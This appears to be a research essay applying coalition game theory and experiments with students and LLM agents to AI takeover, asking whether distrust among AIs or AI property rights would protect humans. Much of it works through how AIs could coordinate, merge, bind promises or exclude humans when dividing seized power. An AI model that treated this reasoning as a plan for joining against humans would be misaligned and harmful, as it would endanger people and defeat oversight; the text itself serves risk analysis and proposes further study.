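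Merging doesn't benefit AIs in every game. If a takeover needs all three AIs, the Shapley value gives each a third. Two that merged would get half between them instead of two thirds, the reverse of the gain an AI makes by posing as two essential players. Absorbing another AI differs from merging with it as a partner because the absorbed AI no longer needs a share. Aziz and colleagues report that, under the Shapley value, a player in a weighted voting game always benefits from absorbing another. An AI would therefore have reason to absorb another, but the other has no reason to agree unless the resulting AI gives some weight to its goals.

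## Experiments with people and AI agents

Most tests of these theories use students, who divide small sums of money in groups of three within a few minutes. The students usually share equally or leave one player out, depending heavily on what two players can get without the third. They almost never cycle endlessly through proposals. Tests with AI agents are newer and rarer.

### Games with and without a stable division

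In *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, Leng ran games very similar to the three-AI game in an experiment with 630 students. Three players could get 150 points together, but each could get nothing alone. The number of points a pair could get varied between games. The table shows three of the games.

| AB, AC and BC can get | Core | All three agreed | A pair formed | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
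| 90, 50, 40 | Many divisions | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 130, 90, 80 | One division | 43% | 57% | Under 1% |
| 140, 100, 90 | Empty | 14% | 85% | Under 1% |

In the middle game, the only division in the core is 70 for A, 60 for B and 20 for C. The Shapley value gives them 60, 55 and 35. When all three players agreed in the second half of the experiment, their shares averaged about 67, 61 and 22, close to the core division. But most groups left someone out. At the core division, A and B together get exactly the 130 they could get as a pair, so they gain nothing by including C and have one more person to persuade.

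Raising each pair's value by 10 points empties the core, and agreements among all three fell from 43 to 14 percent of games. In a second game with an empty core, where the pairs could get 140, 120 and 70, all three agreed in 7 percent of games. The students still reached a deal in all but one of the 1,440 games with an empty core. In the second half of the experiment, those games took less than 20 seconds on average, compared with about 30 seconds when the core contained a single division. Games ended without a deal more often when there were many stable divisions.

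The pairs that formed varied. In the game with values of 140, 100 and 90, the other two players left out C 49 percent of the time, B 27 percent and even A, which had the strongest position, 10 percent. The players' average earnings, including games in which they got nothing, were 66 points for A, 46 for B and 14 for C.

Markets can also produce coalitions that the core does not predict. In *Humans and the core partition*, Collins and Etemadidavan (2022) had people play a version of the glove market. The coalitions that the core predicts formed in about 42 percent of the 62 trial games.

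### Equal shares for two

Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021), in *Equal division among the few*, studied a three-player game in which all players had the same options. All three could share 300 points, or any two could share 260. An equal three-way split gives each player 100, but two players who leave out the third can get 130 each, so the core is empty. A randomly chosen player proposed a deal. If anyone included in it refused, another player made the next proposal.

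The experiment had 108 participants and 720 games. In 86 percent of the games, two players made a deal without the third, and only one game ended with no agreement. Participants left someone out more often as they gained experience. In the basic version, pairs formed in 60 percent of games in the first five rounds and 94 percent in the last five. Pairs also came to share more equally, and by the last round more than 80 percent split the points evenly.

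This is close to the convention of equal two-way splits that von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set describes. But the rules helped prevent a cycle, because the first accepted proposal ended the game, so the player left out could not win back one of the others with a better offer.

In a second version, every player received an extra 100 points whatever happened. These points should not change how selfish players act, because they do not affect what anyone gains by joining or leaving a coalition. Yet pairs formed in 95 percent of games, up from 78 percent in the basic version. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about excluding someone who would still get 100 points. AIs that care only about their own goals would not feel this guilt in either version.

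When all three players are equally useful partners, a shared group identity can influence which two join forces. In *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, Tremewan (2010) sorted people into groups by their taste in paintings and then had them divide money by majority vote. When two of the three players belonged to the same group, those two more often split the money between themselves, and the third earned significantly less, even though taste in paintings had no effect on what any pair could get. Two AIs built by the same company might also choose each other, even if their shared origin doesn't affect what they can gain together.

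Players who expect to meet again have more reason to treat everyone well. In *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games* (Nash, Nagel and colleagues, 2012), three players could hand their power to one of the group, who then divided the gains. An earlier study had tried this method on simulated "robot" players. Within a single round, the strongest player often took roughly the share given by the Shapley value and the nucleolus. Over all the rounds, though, players received similar payoffs, and equal division best predicted the payoffs in about 80 percent of groups. Players tended to vote selfish members out of the deciding role. AIs that expected to divide their gains only once would not risk being voted out later for selfishness.

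### One player the others cannot do without

*Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) reports a bargaining experiment with 144 students in Zurich that tested how an indispensable player fares. One large player and two small ones could get 100 points together, and nobody could get anything without the large player. A deal between the large player and just one small player was worth 10, 30 or 90 points, depending on the session. The students had five minutes to bargain in a public chat, where they could say anything and change their minds until time ran out.

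| Large player and one small player can get | Large player's Shapley value | Large player's nucleolus share | Large player's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 33 | About 34 |
| 30 | 43 | 33 | About 35 |
| 90 | 63 | 90 | About 41 |

In the first two games, an equal split is in the core, so it is both fair and stable. In the third, every core division gives the large player at least 80, because it can play the small players against each other. Some small players did compete for its favor, but it never got 80. An equal split was the most common result in all three games.

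Whenever the large player got more than 50 points, it left out one of the small players. In theory, it should be able to include both and still take most of the gains. That didn't happen, partly because some small players refused low offers. Many deals that excluded someone also came in the last few seconds, which left the excluded player too little time to respond. Players could withdraw from a deal in the chat at any moment, so they could keep switching until the deadline ended the bidding.

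A fourth group of students played a game in which two players could get the whole 100 points and the third added nothing. The Shapley value, the core and the nucleolus all give the third player zero. The students gave the third player about 20 points on average, and that player received something in 48 of 60 games.

Lu and Stancsics also asked the students whether they agreed with the conditions behind these theories. Most supported dividing the whole gain and treating interchangeable players equally. They were divided over whether a player who adds nothing should get nothing. They strongly supported the condition that no group should be able to do better by leaving, yet almost every result in the last two games violated this condition. Some may have misunderstood the question. What individual students endorsed had little connection to what they proposed.

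The Shapley value has matched people's behavior better in other experiments. Lu and Stancsics describe a 1977 experiment by Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth in which an indispensable player needed only one partner to get the whole prize, as in the earlier example of a takeover that needs A and either B or C. The results were close to the Shapley value, although the indispensable player got less when the players could communicate more. In a 2022 study, Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen had outside observers divide the gains among three players. A blend of the Shapley value and an equal split described the observers' choices well.

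These results only weakly support the idea that independent agents would converge on the Shapley value. People with no stake in the division choose shares fairly close to it, but the players often prefer equal shares, which need no calculation and are easy to propose. AIs could do the calculation quickly, so they would have less reason to choose the simpler rule.

### Allies who remove each other

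In all the experiments described so far, players could rely on the experimenter to pay them what they had agreed. Jandoc tested the junta model, in which members can turn on each other after removing a rival. A total of 132 students in Hawaii played more than 500 three-player games. The players had powers of 20, 35 and 45 and usually competed for $5, which the survivors shared in proportion to their power.

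In theory, all three players should stay together, because the weaker member of any pair would be eliminated next. They did so in only about 30 percent of the early games. In at least half of the first few games, a single player took the whole prize.

The weakest player often made the mistake that the theory rules out. When the player with power 20 proposed an alliance with the player with power 35 and it formed, the stronger player took everything in 79 percent of cases. Proposing this alliance was also the most profitable strategy for the player with power 35, who earned $2.84 on average instead of the $1.75 they would have received if all three had stayed together. A player who understands the theory can therefore do better by departing from it when others are likely to make mistakes.

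Outcomes moved closer to the prediction as players gained experience, and all three players stayed together in about 40 percent of the later games. The figure was above 60 percent when the prize for the last game was $50. But only five sessions offered that prize, and Jandoc's statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether its size explains the higher figure.

AIs would probably be better than students at seeing two moves ahead. But a coalition that should last can still break up if one member is shortsighted, or if another member thinks it is and tries to take advantage.

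Strength was a disadvantage in other experiments too. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) confirmed in the laboratory and on two online platforms that coalitions often exclude the player with the most resources. Strong players asked for larger shares, and weaker players, expecting this, approached each other from the start. Experiments in *Too Big to Prevail* also show that being too strong can hurt a player when coalition members can renegotiate the split after the coalition forms. These experiments suggest that weaker players may avoid a strong one even when they fear only a smaller share, rather than removal as in the junta model.

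### Sharing an oil field

Businesses face the same kind of problem with much more at stake. Jandoc gives an example from the Texas oil fields, which the economist Gary Libecap studied. When several firms drill into the same underground pool, each has a reason to pump more than is good for the field as a whole. They can all gain by letting one firm run the field and divide the returns among them. The usual formula gives each firm a share in proportion to the land it holds above the pool.

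Jandoc notes that private information can make it hard to agree on a formula. Acreage is easy to measure, but plots of the same size may hold different amounts of oil. A firm that knows its land is unusually good would want more than its share by acreage, and the other firms may not be able to check its claim. Similarly, AIs could easily agree to divide gains in proportion to hardware, which they can count, but argue over capabilities that only their owner can measure.

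### Language models choosing teams

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied coalitions among six AI agents, two each running on the large language models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents formed teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay in its team or move, but only one could move. An episode ended when every agent chose to stay or after 30 rounds.

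The experiment had 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of forming teams. The table shows how often each method produced a stable result and how consistently the agents answered when asked to compare the same two teams again.

| Method | Stable episodes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% | Not reported |
| Asking each agent directly for its preference | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Joining the team with the highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 |
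| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Taking a vote among several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| A five-step prompt about coalitions | 73.2% | 0.86 |

The five-step prompt told each agent to compare the members' abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each team would do, consider the overhead of coordination, and then state a preference. With this prompt, teams made up only of Claude or GPT-4 agents were stable in about 80 percent of episodes, compared with 62 percent for Llama agents.

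Stability here is a weaker condition than being in the core. Guo and colleagues counted an episode as stable if no *single* agent wanted to move, but did not test whether two or more agents would rather leave together. In the stronger-pair version of the three-AI game, every division of the 120 units would pass this single-agent test, even though the core is empty.

The agents also had nothing to bargain over, because a formula set their payoffs. It calculated each team's value from its members' abilities, subtracted a cost that rose with team size, and divided the result equally. Every agent would get more than 0.51 by working alone and less than 0.20 in any team. If the agents had maximized their payoffs, the only stable arrangement would have been for all six to work alone.

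Guo and colleagues judged stability by the agents' stated preferences, which did not always match the payoff formula. In one episode counted as stable, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined two others because their knowledge complemented its skill in mathematics. By the formula, its payoff would have fallen from about 0.57 to 0.04. The stability rates therefore show how consistently the agents preferred their current team, but are weak evidence of whether that team gave them the highest payoff.

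In one unstable episode that Guo and colleagues observed, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same team because it kept changing its answer. Majority bargaining produces similar cycles even when every agent's preferences are consistent. More consistent reasoning could therefore prevent the agent's switching, but not the cycles in majority bargaining.

Guo and colleagues also review other recent work on language models and coalitions, most of which studies different questions. In a 2025 system called Shapley-Coop, agents in a fixed team estimate how much each member contributed. Another system, DAO-Agent, calculates contributions in order to distribute rewards that a blockchain can verify. Other researchers used language models to write compromise proposals for groups, or to detect alliances from players' messages in the strategy game *Diplomacy*. A 2024 experiment had language models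 negotiate among several parties but did not analyze which coalitions would be stable.

### How far the results might carry over

Of these findings, the tendency of two players to leave out a third seems the most likely to apply to powerful AI systems. It follows from self-interest and simple arithmetic, and in Funaki and colleagues' experiment it grew stronger as people gained experience and when they had less reason to feel guilty. Equal division among all three is less certain to apply, because it seems to depend partly on people's sense of fairness. Language models might pick up the habit of dividing equally from the human writing they learn from, but further training could weaken it.

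The speed of agreement is also hard to extrapolate. Most of these games ended at a deadline or with a binding first deal, and the experimenter enforced the result. AIs dividing real power might have no deadline, no binding deals and no one to enforce the result. Students also had up to 30 rounds to learn. A takeover might happen only once, although AIs could rehearse it in simulation.

Almost all the evidence comes from groups of three, which contain only three pairs. With ten or a hundred AIs, finding a profitable coalition could be much harder, and a long series of small defections might be more likely. The experiment with six AI agents did not test whether groups would defect, and it used models from early 2024, which are far less capable than those available in late 2026.

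None of these studies documents a case of AI agents dividing gains they had won for themselves, and none tests misaligned systems that share real power. They don't rule out that such a case had occurred by late 2026, since none looked for one outside the laboratory. A simple next step would be to have current models play Leng's games with a private channel between each pair and the option to break a deal after making it.

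## Whether instability among AIs would protect humans

If AIs couldn't agree on how to divide what they took from humans, perhaps they would never take it. Robin Hanson's argument about a shared constitution rests on this thought. Yudkowsky's account of it in *Timeless Decision Theory* is one sentence long, followed by "Or something along those lines," so any list of the premises is partly a reconstruction:

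1. Humans and AIs live under a constitution that gives each of them something.
2. If the AIs replaced it with a compact that left humans out, some other majority could gain by replacing that compact too.
3. The AIs foresee the resulting chaos and expect to do worse in it than under the constitution.
4. So they leave the constitution alone.

Yudkowsky reports the second step and the conclusion. The third step is needed to connect them, because chaos deters only those who expect to lose from it.

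### Testing the argument

Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, have three votes each and the humans have two. Votes stand for power of any kind. A majority of the 11 votes is six, so any two AIs can win. There are 120 units to divide, and the constitution gives 30 to each AI and 30 to the humans.

The second step is correct, but it also applies to the constitution. A and B hold 60 units between them and could take all 120. The core is empty, so no division is stable, including the one in the constitution. If the constitution lasts, it must be for some other reason, such as the difficulty of switching.

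The third step is weaker. Suppose the AIs abandon the constitution and then regroup endlessly in pairs that split everything equally. If all three pairs are equally common, each AI has 60 units two thirds of the time, or 40 on average. That is 10 more than it had before, because the AIs now share the humans' 30 units. An AI that foresaw this instability would still choose it, unless the regrouping wasted more than a quarter of the total.

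That quarter is the humans' share under the constitution, and the same rule holds for other shares. If humans had only 1 percent, the AIs would lose by starting a conflict that wasted slightly more than 1 percent. Hanson's argument therefore implies that a small human share is much safer than a large one.

It also works better if the AIs dislike risk. Suppose an AI values x units at √x and expects the regrouping to stop at a random moment, which gives it a two-thirds chance of 60 units. That chance is worth only about 26.7 guaranteed units to it, so it prefers the constitution's 30.

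But the AIs could instead split everything equally among themselves and take 40 units each. This compact would also be unstable, but less so than the constitution, because two AIs could gain 20 units each by breaking the compact and 30 each by breaking the constitution. If each AI lost 25 units by breaking an agreement, no pair would gain overall by breaking the compact, but a pair would still gain by breaking the constitution. The constitution's one advantage is that it already exists, so the three AIs would have to break it to adopt the compact. Each would then lose 25 units in order to gain 10.

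The regrouping may never involve humans. One AI and the humans have only five votes between them, so an AI shut out by the other two gains nothing by recruiting humans. It has to win over one of the other AIs. The AIs can cycle through the coalitions AB, AC and BC forever while the humans get nothing.

### When AIs need human votes

If the humans have one more vote, for a total of three, a majority of the 12 votes is seven, and two AIs have only six. Any three of the four parties can then win, so the humans are as useful to a coalition as any AI. If the three AIs shut them out and take 40 units each, the humans can offer two of the AIs 45 each and keep 30.

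The table shows what happens with other numbers of human votes, while each AI still has three.

| Humans' votes | Who can win | Core | Humans' Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | Any two AIs | Empty | 0 |
| 3 | Any three of the four parties | Empty | 1/4 |
| Between 3 and 9 | The humans with any AI, or all three AIs | Empty | 1/2 |
| 9 | The humans with any AI | Everything goes to the humans | 3/4 |
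| More than 9 | The humans alone | Everything goes to the humans | 1 |

The core is empty in the first three rows, yet the humans' Shapley share ranges from zero to one half. So knowing that the AIs' coalitions are unstable doesn't tell us whether humans are safe. Whether humans could help an AI that is trying to break up a coalition matters much more.

With three equal AIs, or any other odd number, humans stop mattering once each AI is more powerful than all of humanity. An even number is better for humans, because the AIs can tie. If four AIs had three votes each, humans with two votes, or even a fraction of one, could break a tie between two pairs. But if one of the four AIs doubled its votes to six, humans with two votes would be irrelevant again.

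Humans may not act together either. If two human factions had 1.5 votes each and bargained separately, two AIs could win with the support of only one faction. The factions' combined Shapley share would be a fifth, compared with a quarter if humans bargained together.

A constitution could give humans any number of votes. In Hanson's pie example, each of the ten agents has one. But human votes count only while the AIs respect the constitution, and the argument was supposed to explain why they would. If the AIs can ignore a ballot, each agent's weight depends on its military and economic power.

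Distrust among AIs could help humans even when two AIs are strong enough to win without human help. Suppose that, under the junta model's rules, three AIs have powers of 3, 3.1 and 3.2, and humans have 2. No pair of AIs would last, so the two weaker AIs would join the humans and remove the strongest. The humans would need a power of only slightly more than 0.1 to stop the stronger of their two partners from overpowering the weaker.

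In this case, instability among AIs protects humans. The protection disappears if two AIs can make their promises binding, for example by inspecting each other's code or by merging.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi makes a related argument that doesn't depend on coalitions endlessly regrouping. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), he proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property. An AI that helped seize human property would then have to worry that its own might be seized next. It would also find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing if they expected to lose what they earned.

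Assadi compares humans to the people of Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, and they could easily win a war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody else's property would seem safe afterwards.

The less humans own, the smaller the risk that would deter an AI from helping to take it. Suppose humans own 10 percent of all wealth, and the AIs would divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI would become about 11 percent richer. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would refuse to take part if doing so raised its chance of later losing everything by more than 10 percentage points. If humans owned 1 percent, an added risk of just over one percentage point would be enough. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property whatever humans do, so the 1 percent case is closer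 to what he predicts.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay prompted by Hanson's claims about law, gives two reasons why the fear might be reasonable. First, one successful seizure makes everyone more confident that the next will succeed, so more agents would join it, and members of the first majority could be in the next minority. Second, organizing a majority is dangerous because anyone who hears of the plan can report it. Neither reason depends on compassion, so both could apply to AIs. But the second is much weaker if three AIs hold most of the power, since three conspirators are far easier to organize than millions.

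Assadi cites as historical evidence the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property and trade between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also suffering from a world war and a civil war, so the policy can't explain the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were running farms and factories, and taking it from humans who no longer worked might do much less damage.

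Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have property and contract rights, but they rely on trade between AIs and humans. In one example, a war that the two sides are equally likely to win would destroy 20 percent of all resources, so each side prefers any peaceful split that gives it more than 40 percent. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95 percent, they could expect 76 percent from a war, so humans could keep at most 24 percent in a peaceful split.

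Trade makes peace more valuable to both humans and AIs, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this incentive ends if humans have nothing left worth buying. It could also fail if AIs coordinated easily with many copies of themselves, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to reproduce. Assadi wants his argument to hold even when human labor is worthless.

He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI labs, so he has a professional interest in AI development continuing. Whether his argument is sound still depends on its premises, which the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, questioned at length.

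### Where AIs might draw the line

Filan's main objection on AXRP was that property rights are useful because they get productive agents to work and invest. If humans produce nothing, AIs could take their property and still respect the property of everyone who works. A working AI would then have little reason to expect to lose its own property next.

Assadi replied that working AIs will become obsolete too. In Assadi's example, weak, medium and strong AIs all have jobs at first. The weak ones will eventually have nothing useful to do but will still own their savings, which is the position humans are in. A rule that lets others rob anyone who has stopped working is therefore bad for anyone who will have to stop. Filan found it plausible that AI progress would continue after humans became obsolete. But he could imagine a distant limit beyond which the best AIs would have no successors to fear,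 and he thought developers might design AIs that were easy to upgrade. Assadi asked why humans couldn't upgrade themselves too.

Even AIs that don't fear becoming obsolete might need weaker AIs. Filan imagined top AIs doing 60 percent of the work and weaker AIs doing the rest. If the top AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the top AIs could instead seize the weaker AIs' hardware and run copies of themselves on it. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the hardware first, since computers are much easier to ruin than land. Filan expected owners to protect valuable computers better. Both considered the question open.

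The reply about obsolescence also assumes that AIs would group humans with other obsolete owners, when they could treat humans as a separate category. An AI that might become obsolete has a reason to support a rule against robbing obsolete AIs. But it will never become human, so it could support that rule and still rob humans.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book, that AIs could consistently respect each other's property and ignore that of humans. In the same way, if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief who might rob you. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* also acknowledges that if a minority stands out clearly enough, robbing it looks like a special case and sets less of a precedent. A clear division also reduces the need for a conspiracy, because everyone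 can guess which side the others will take.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi doubts that AIs would side with each other against humans. He argues that most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war, and that current AIs don't seem to have a particularly alien culture. Coalitions that mix humans and AIs seem just as natural to him. He thinks denying AIs rights would make the division between humans and AIs more prominent, and notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people.

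Hanson had already recommended, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both, and that they settle disputes through the same institutions. His *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) suggests that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans, humans could live comfortably on their property long after their skills have lost their value.

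Yudkowsky and Soares expect that condition to fail. If AIs relied on mutual inspection or a jointly built AI, humans couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. The AIs would then have their own way of keeping peace among themselves, so they could discard human law without endangering that peace.

Assadi's counterexample is Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't take his property. But both live under a government stronger than either. If AIs became too powerful for human governments to control, only other AIs could restrain them.

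Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that the mice would end up with little or no real power, but don't try to predict how the human residents would change the laws. The comparison is most convincing against arrangements in which humans own nearly everything. It is less convincing when humans own only a little, because AIs could leave a small holding alone without giving up much, although people have rarely left animals even a small share.

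Humans' treatment of animals is also a difficulty for Assadi's argument. People who expect AIs to surpass them could stop killing pigs to set a better precedent, yet Filan was fairly sure that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi answered that animals don't practice mutual restraint, and that most humans have never considered the precedent they might be setting. AIs would know from the start that other AIs will succeed them. Still, the people who have thought most about being surpassed don't seem to have changed their diets much.

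Expropriation could also begin even if fear restrains most of the AIs. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of attempting expropriation, and that the others would have less reason to hold back once one had started. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 percent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police each other.

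### Which side AIs would take

Hanson doubts that AIs would unite against humans. In *Why not wait on AI risk*, he argues that competition would limit the harm AIs do, as it limits the harm that armies and employers do now. Each AI would have rivals, and humans would have AI advisors. He finds it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, disagreed with him in an online discussion. Kokotajlo thought that even AIs that coordinate only as well as humans do would probably attempt a coup once they were likely to succeed. He argued that AIs will differ systematically from humans in what they want, so the obvious division is between AIs and humans. He added that even if humans helped most of the AIs remove one AI, the remaining AIs would keep gaining power relative to humans, and humans would eventually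 be more of a burden than a help to their own side.

The odds for humans are uncomfortable even if nobody's power changes. If humans and three equally powerful AIs formed a group that removed one member at random, then another, humans would be among the last two only half the time, and they would then face the remaining AI without allies.

Hanson replied that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had mentioned how humans ganged up on horses, and Hanson pointed out that horses didn't build humans or bring each of them into a horse society as the servant of a particular horse.

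Kokotajlo didn't think such a start would matter much. He imagined Atlantis, an island that begins hiring Europeans after 1500 but forbids its own people to learn European ideas. By 1800 the newcomers outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. They came on the islanders' terms, as craftsmen, servants and slaves, but Kokotajlo would not expect the islanders to stay in control.

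In colonial history, European powers divided much of Africa among themselves fairly peacefully, but they also fought over colonies, and some native peoples gained by choosing the right ally. Assadi adds that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. The closest case he finds to a rational total expropriation is 19th-century Tasmania, where the settlers and the Tasmanians had never shared a system of property. But partial losses can be severe. Thomas Jefferson's policy toward American Indians, which Assadi considers economically rational, aimed to take most of their land. Humans might likewise survive a takeover by AIs but lose most of what they own.

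Some people expect a different division, in which AIs that partly share human goals side with humans. The other AIs would have less in common with each other and would ally only in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. Suppose that in the example where humans have two votes, A always votes with them. Their bloc has five votes, B and C have three each, and any two of these three parties can win. But A could already win with either B or C, so the humans add nothing to its bargaining power, and what they get depends on how much A cares about them. If B sides with them too, A and B can protect them with their own six votes. In both cases, humans depend on the goals of the AIs on their side, and instability among the others adds little protection.

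Humans could also try to pay an AI that doesn't care about them for its help, perhaps in exposing the other AIs' plans. They would have an advantage in negotiating because they can put a promise into law and uphold that law, while an AI planning a coup has to ask its partners to trust it even as it breaks the law and lies to humans. But humans might not offer enough, and if two AIs accused each other, humans might not be able to tell which one was honest.

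### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how many powerful AIs there will be and how quickly they will improve. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the world, since nobody could threaten it. This could happen if AIs improved their own software in a runaway process. In the model he uses, whether it does depends on how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above one, progress accelerates even without more chips, and if it is below one, progress fizzles out.

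Assadi thought the recent figure had about an even chance of being above one. But recent progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, and a runaway process would move too quickly for either supply to keep up. He therefore put the chance of a runaway process at 5 to 10 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single dominant AI is plausible but call the question hard. Barnett, who writes on AI and its risks, thinks it more likely that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead.

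Even Assadi doesn't think property rights would make humans safe. On AXRP, he estimated the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 percent if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

The two sides also disagree about how well AIs could coordinate. Assadi doubts that inspection would solve the problem, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. If two AIs jointly built a third to enforce a treaty, one of them might hide a back door in it. But according to the abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), law is valuable to people partly because they have limited memories, play favorites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limitations have less reason to value it. If AIs could bind themselves reliably, they could agree on a division that excluded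 humans without any of them having to fear being excluded next.

If coordination stays difficult, much depends on how AIs would interpret the seizure of human property. Assadi thinks they would see it as a threat to all property, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they would find it no more alarming than a man collecting eggs. If humans owned 1 percent of the world's wealth, a change of one percentage point in each AI's expectations could decide the matter, and none of these writers offers a measurement nearly that precise. As a start, researchers could run a small experiment in which AI agents trade and invest, let them vote to take an idle player's savings, and see whether the agents that took the money invested less afterwards.
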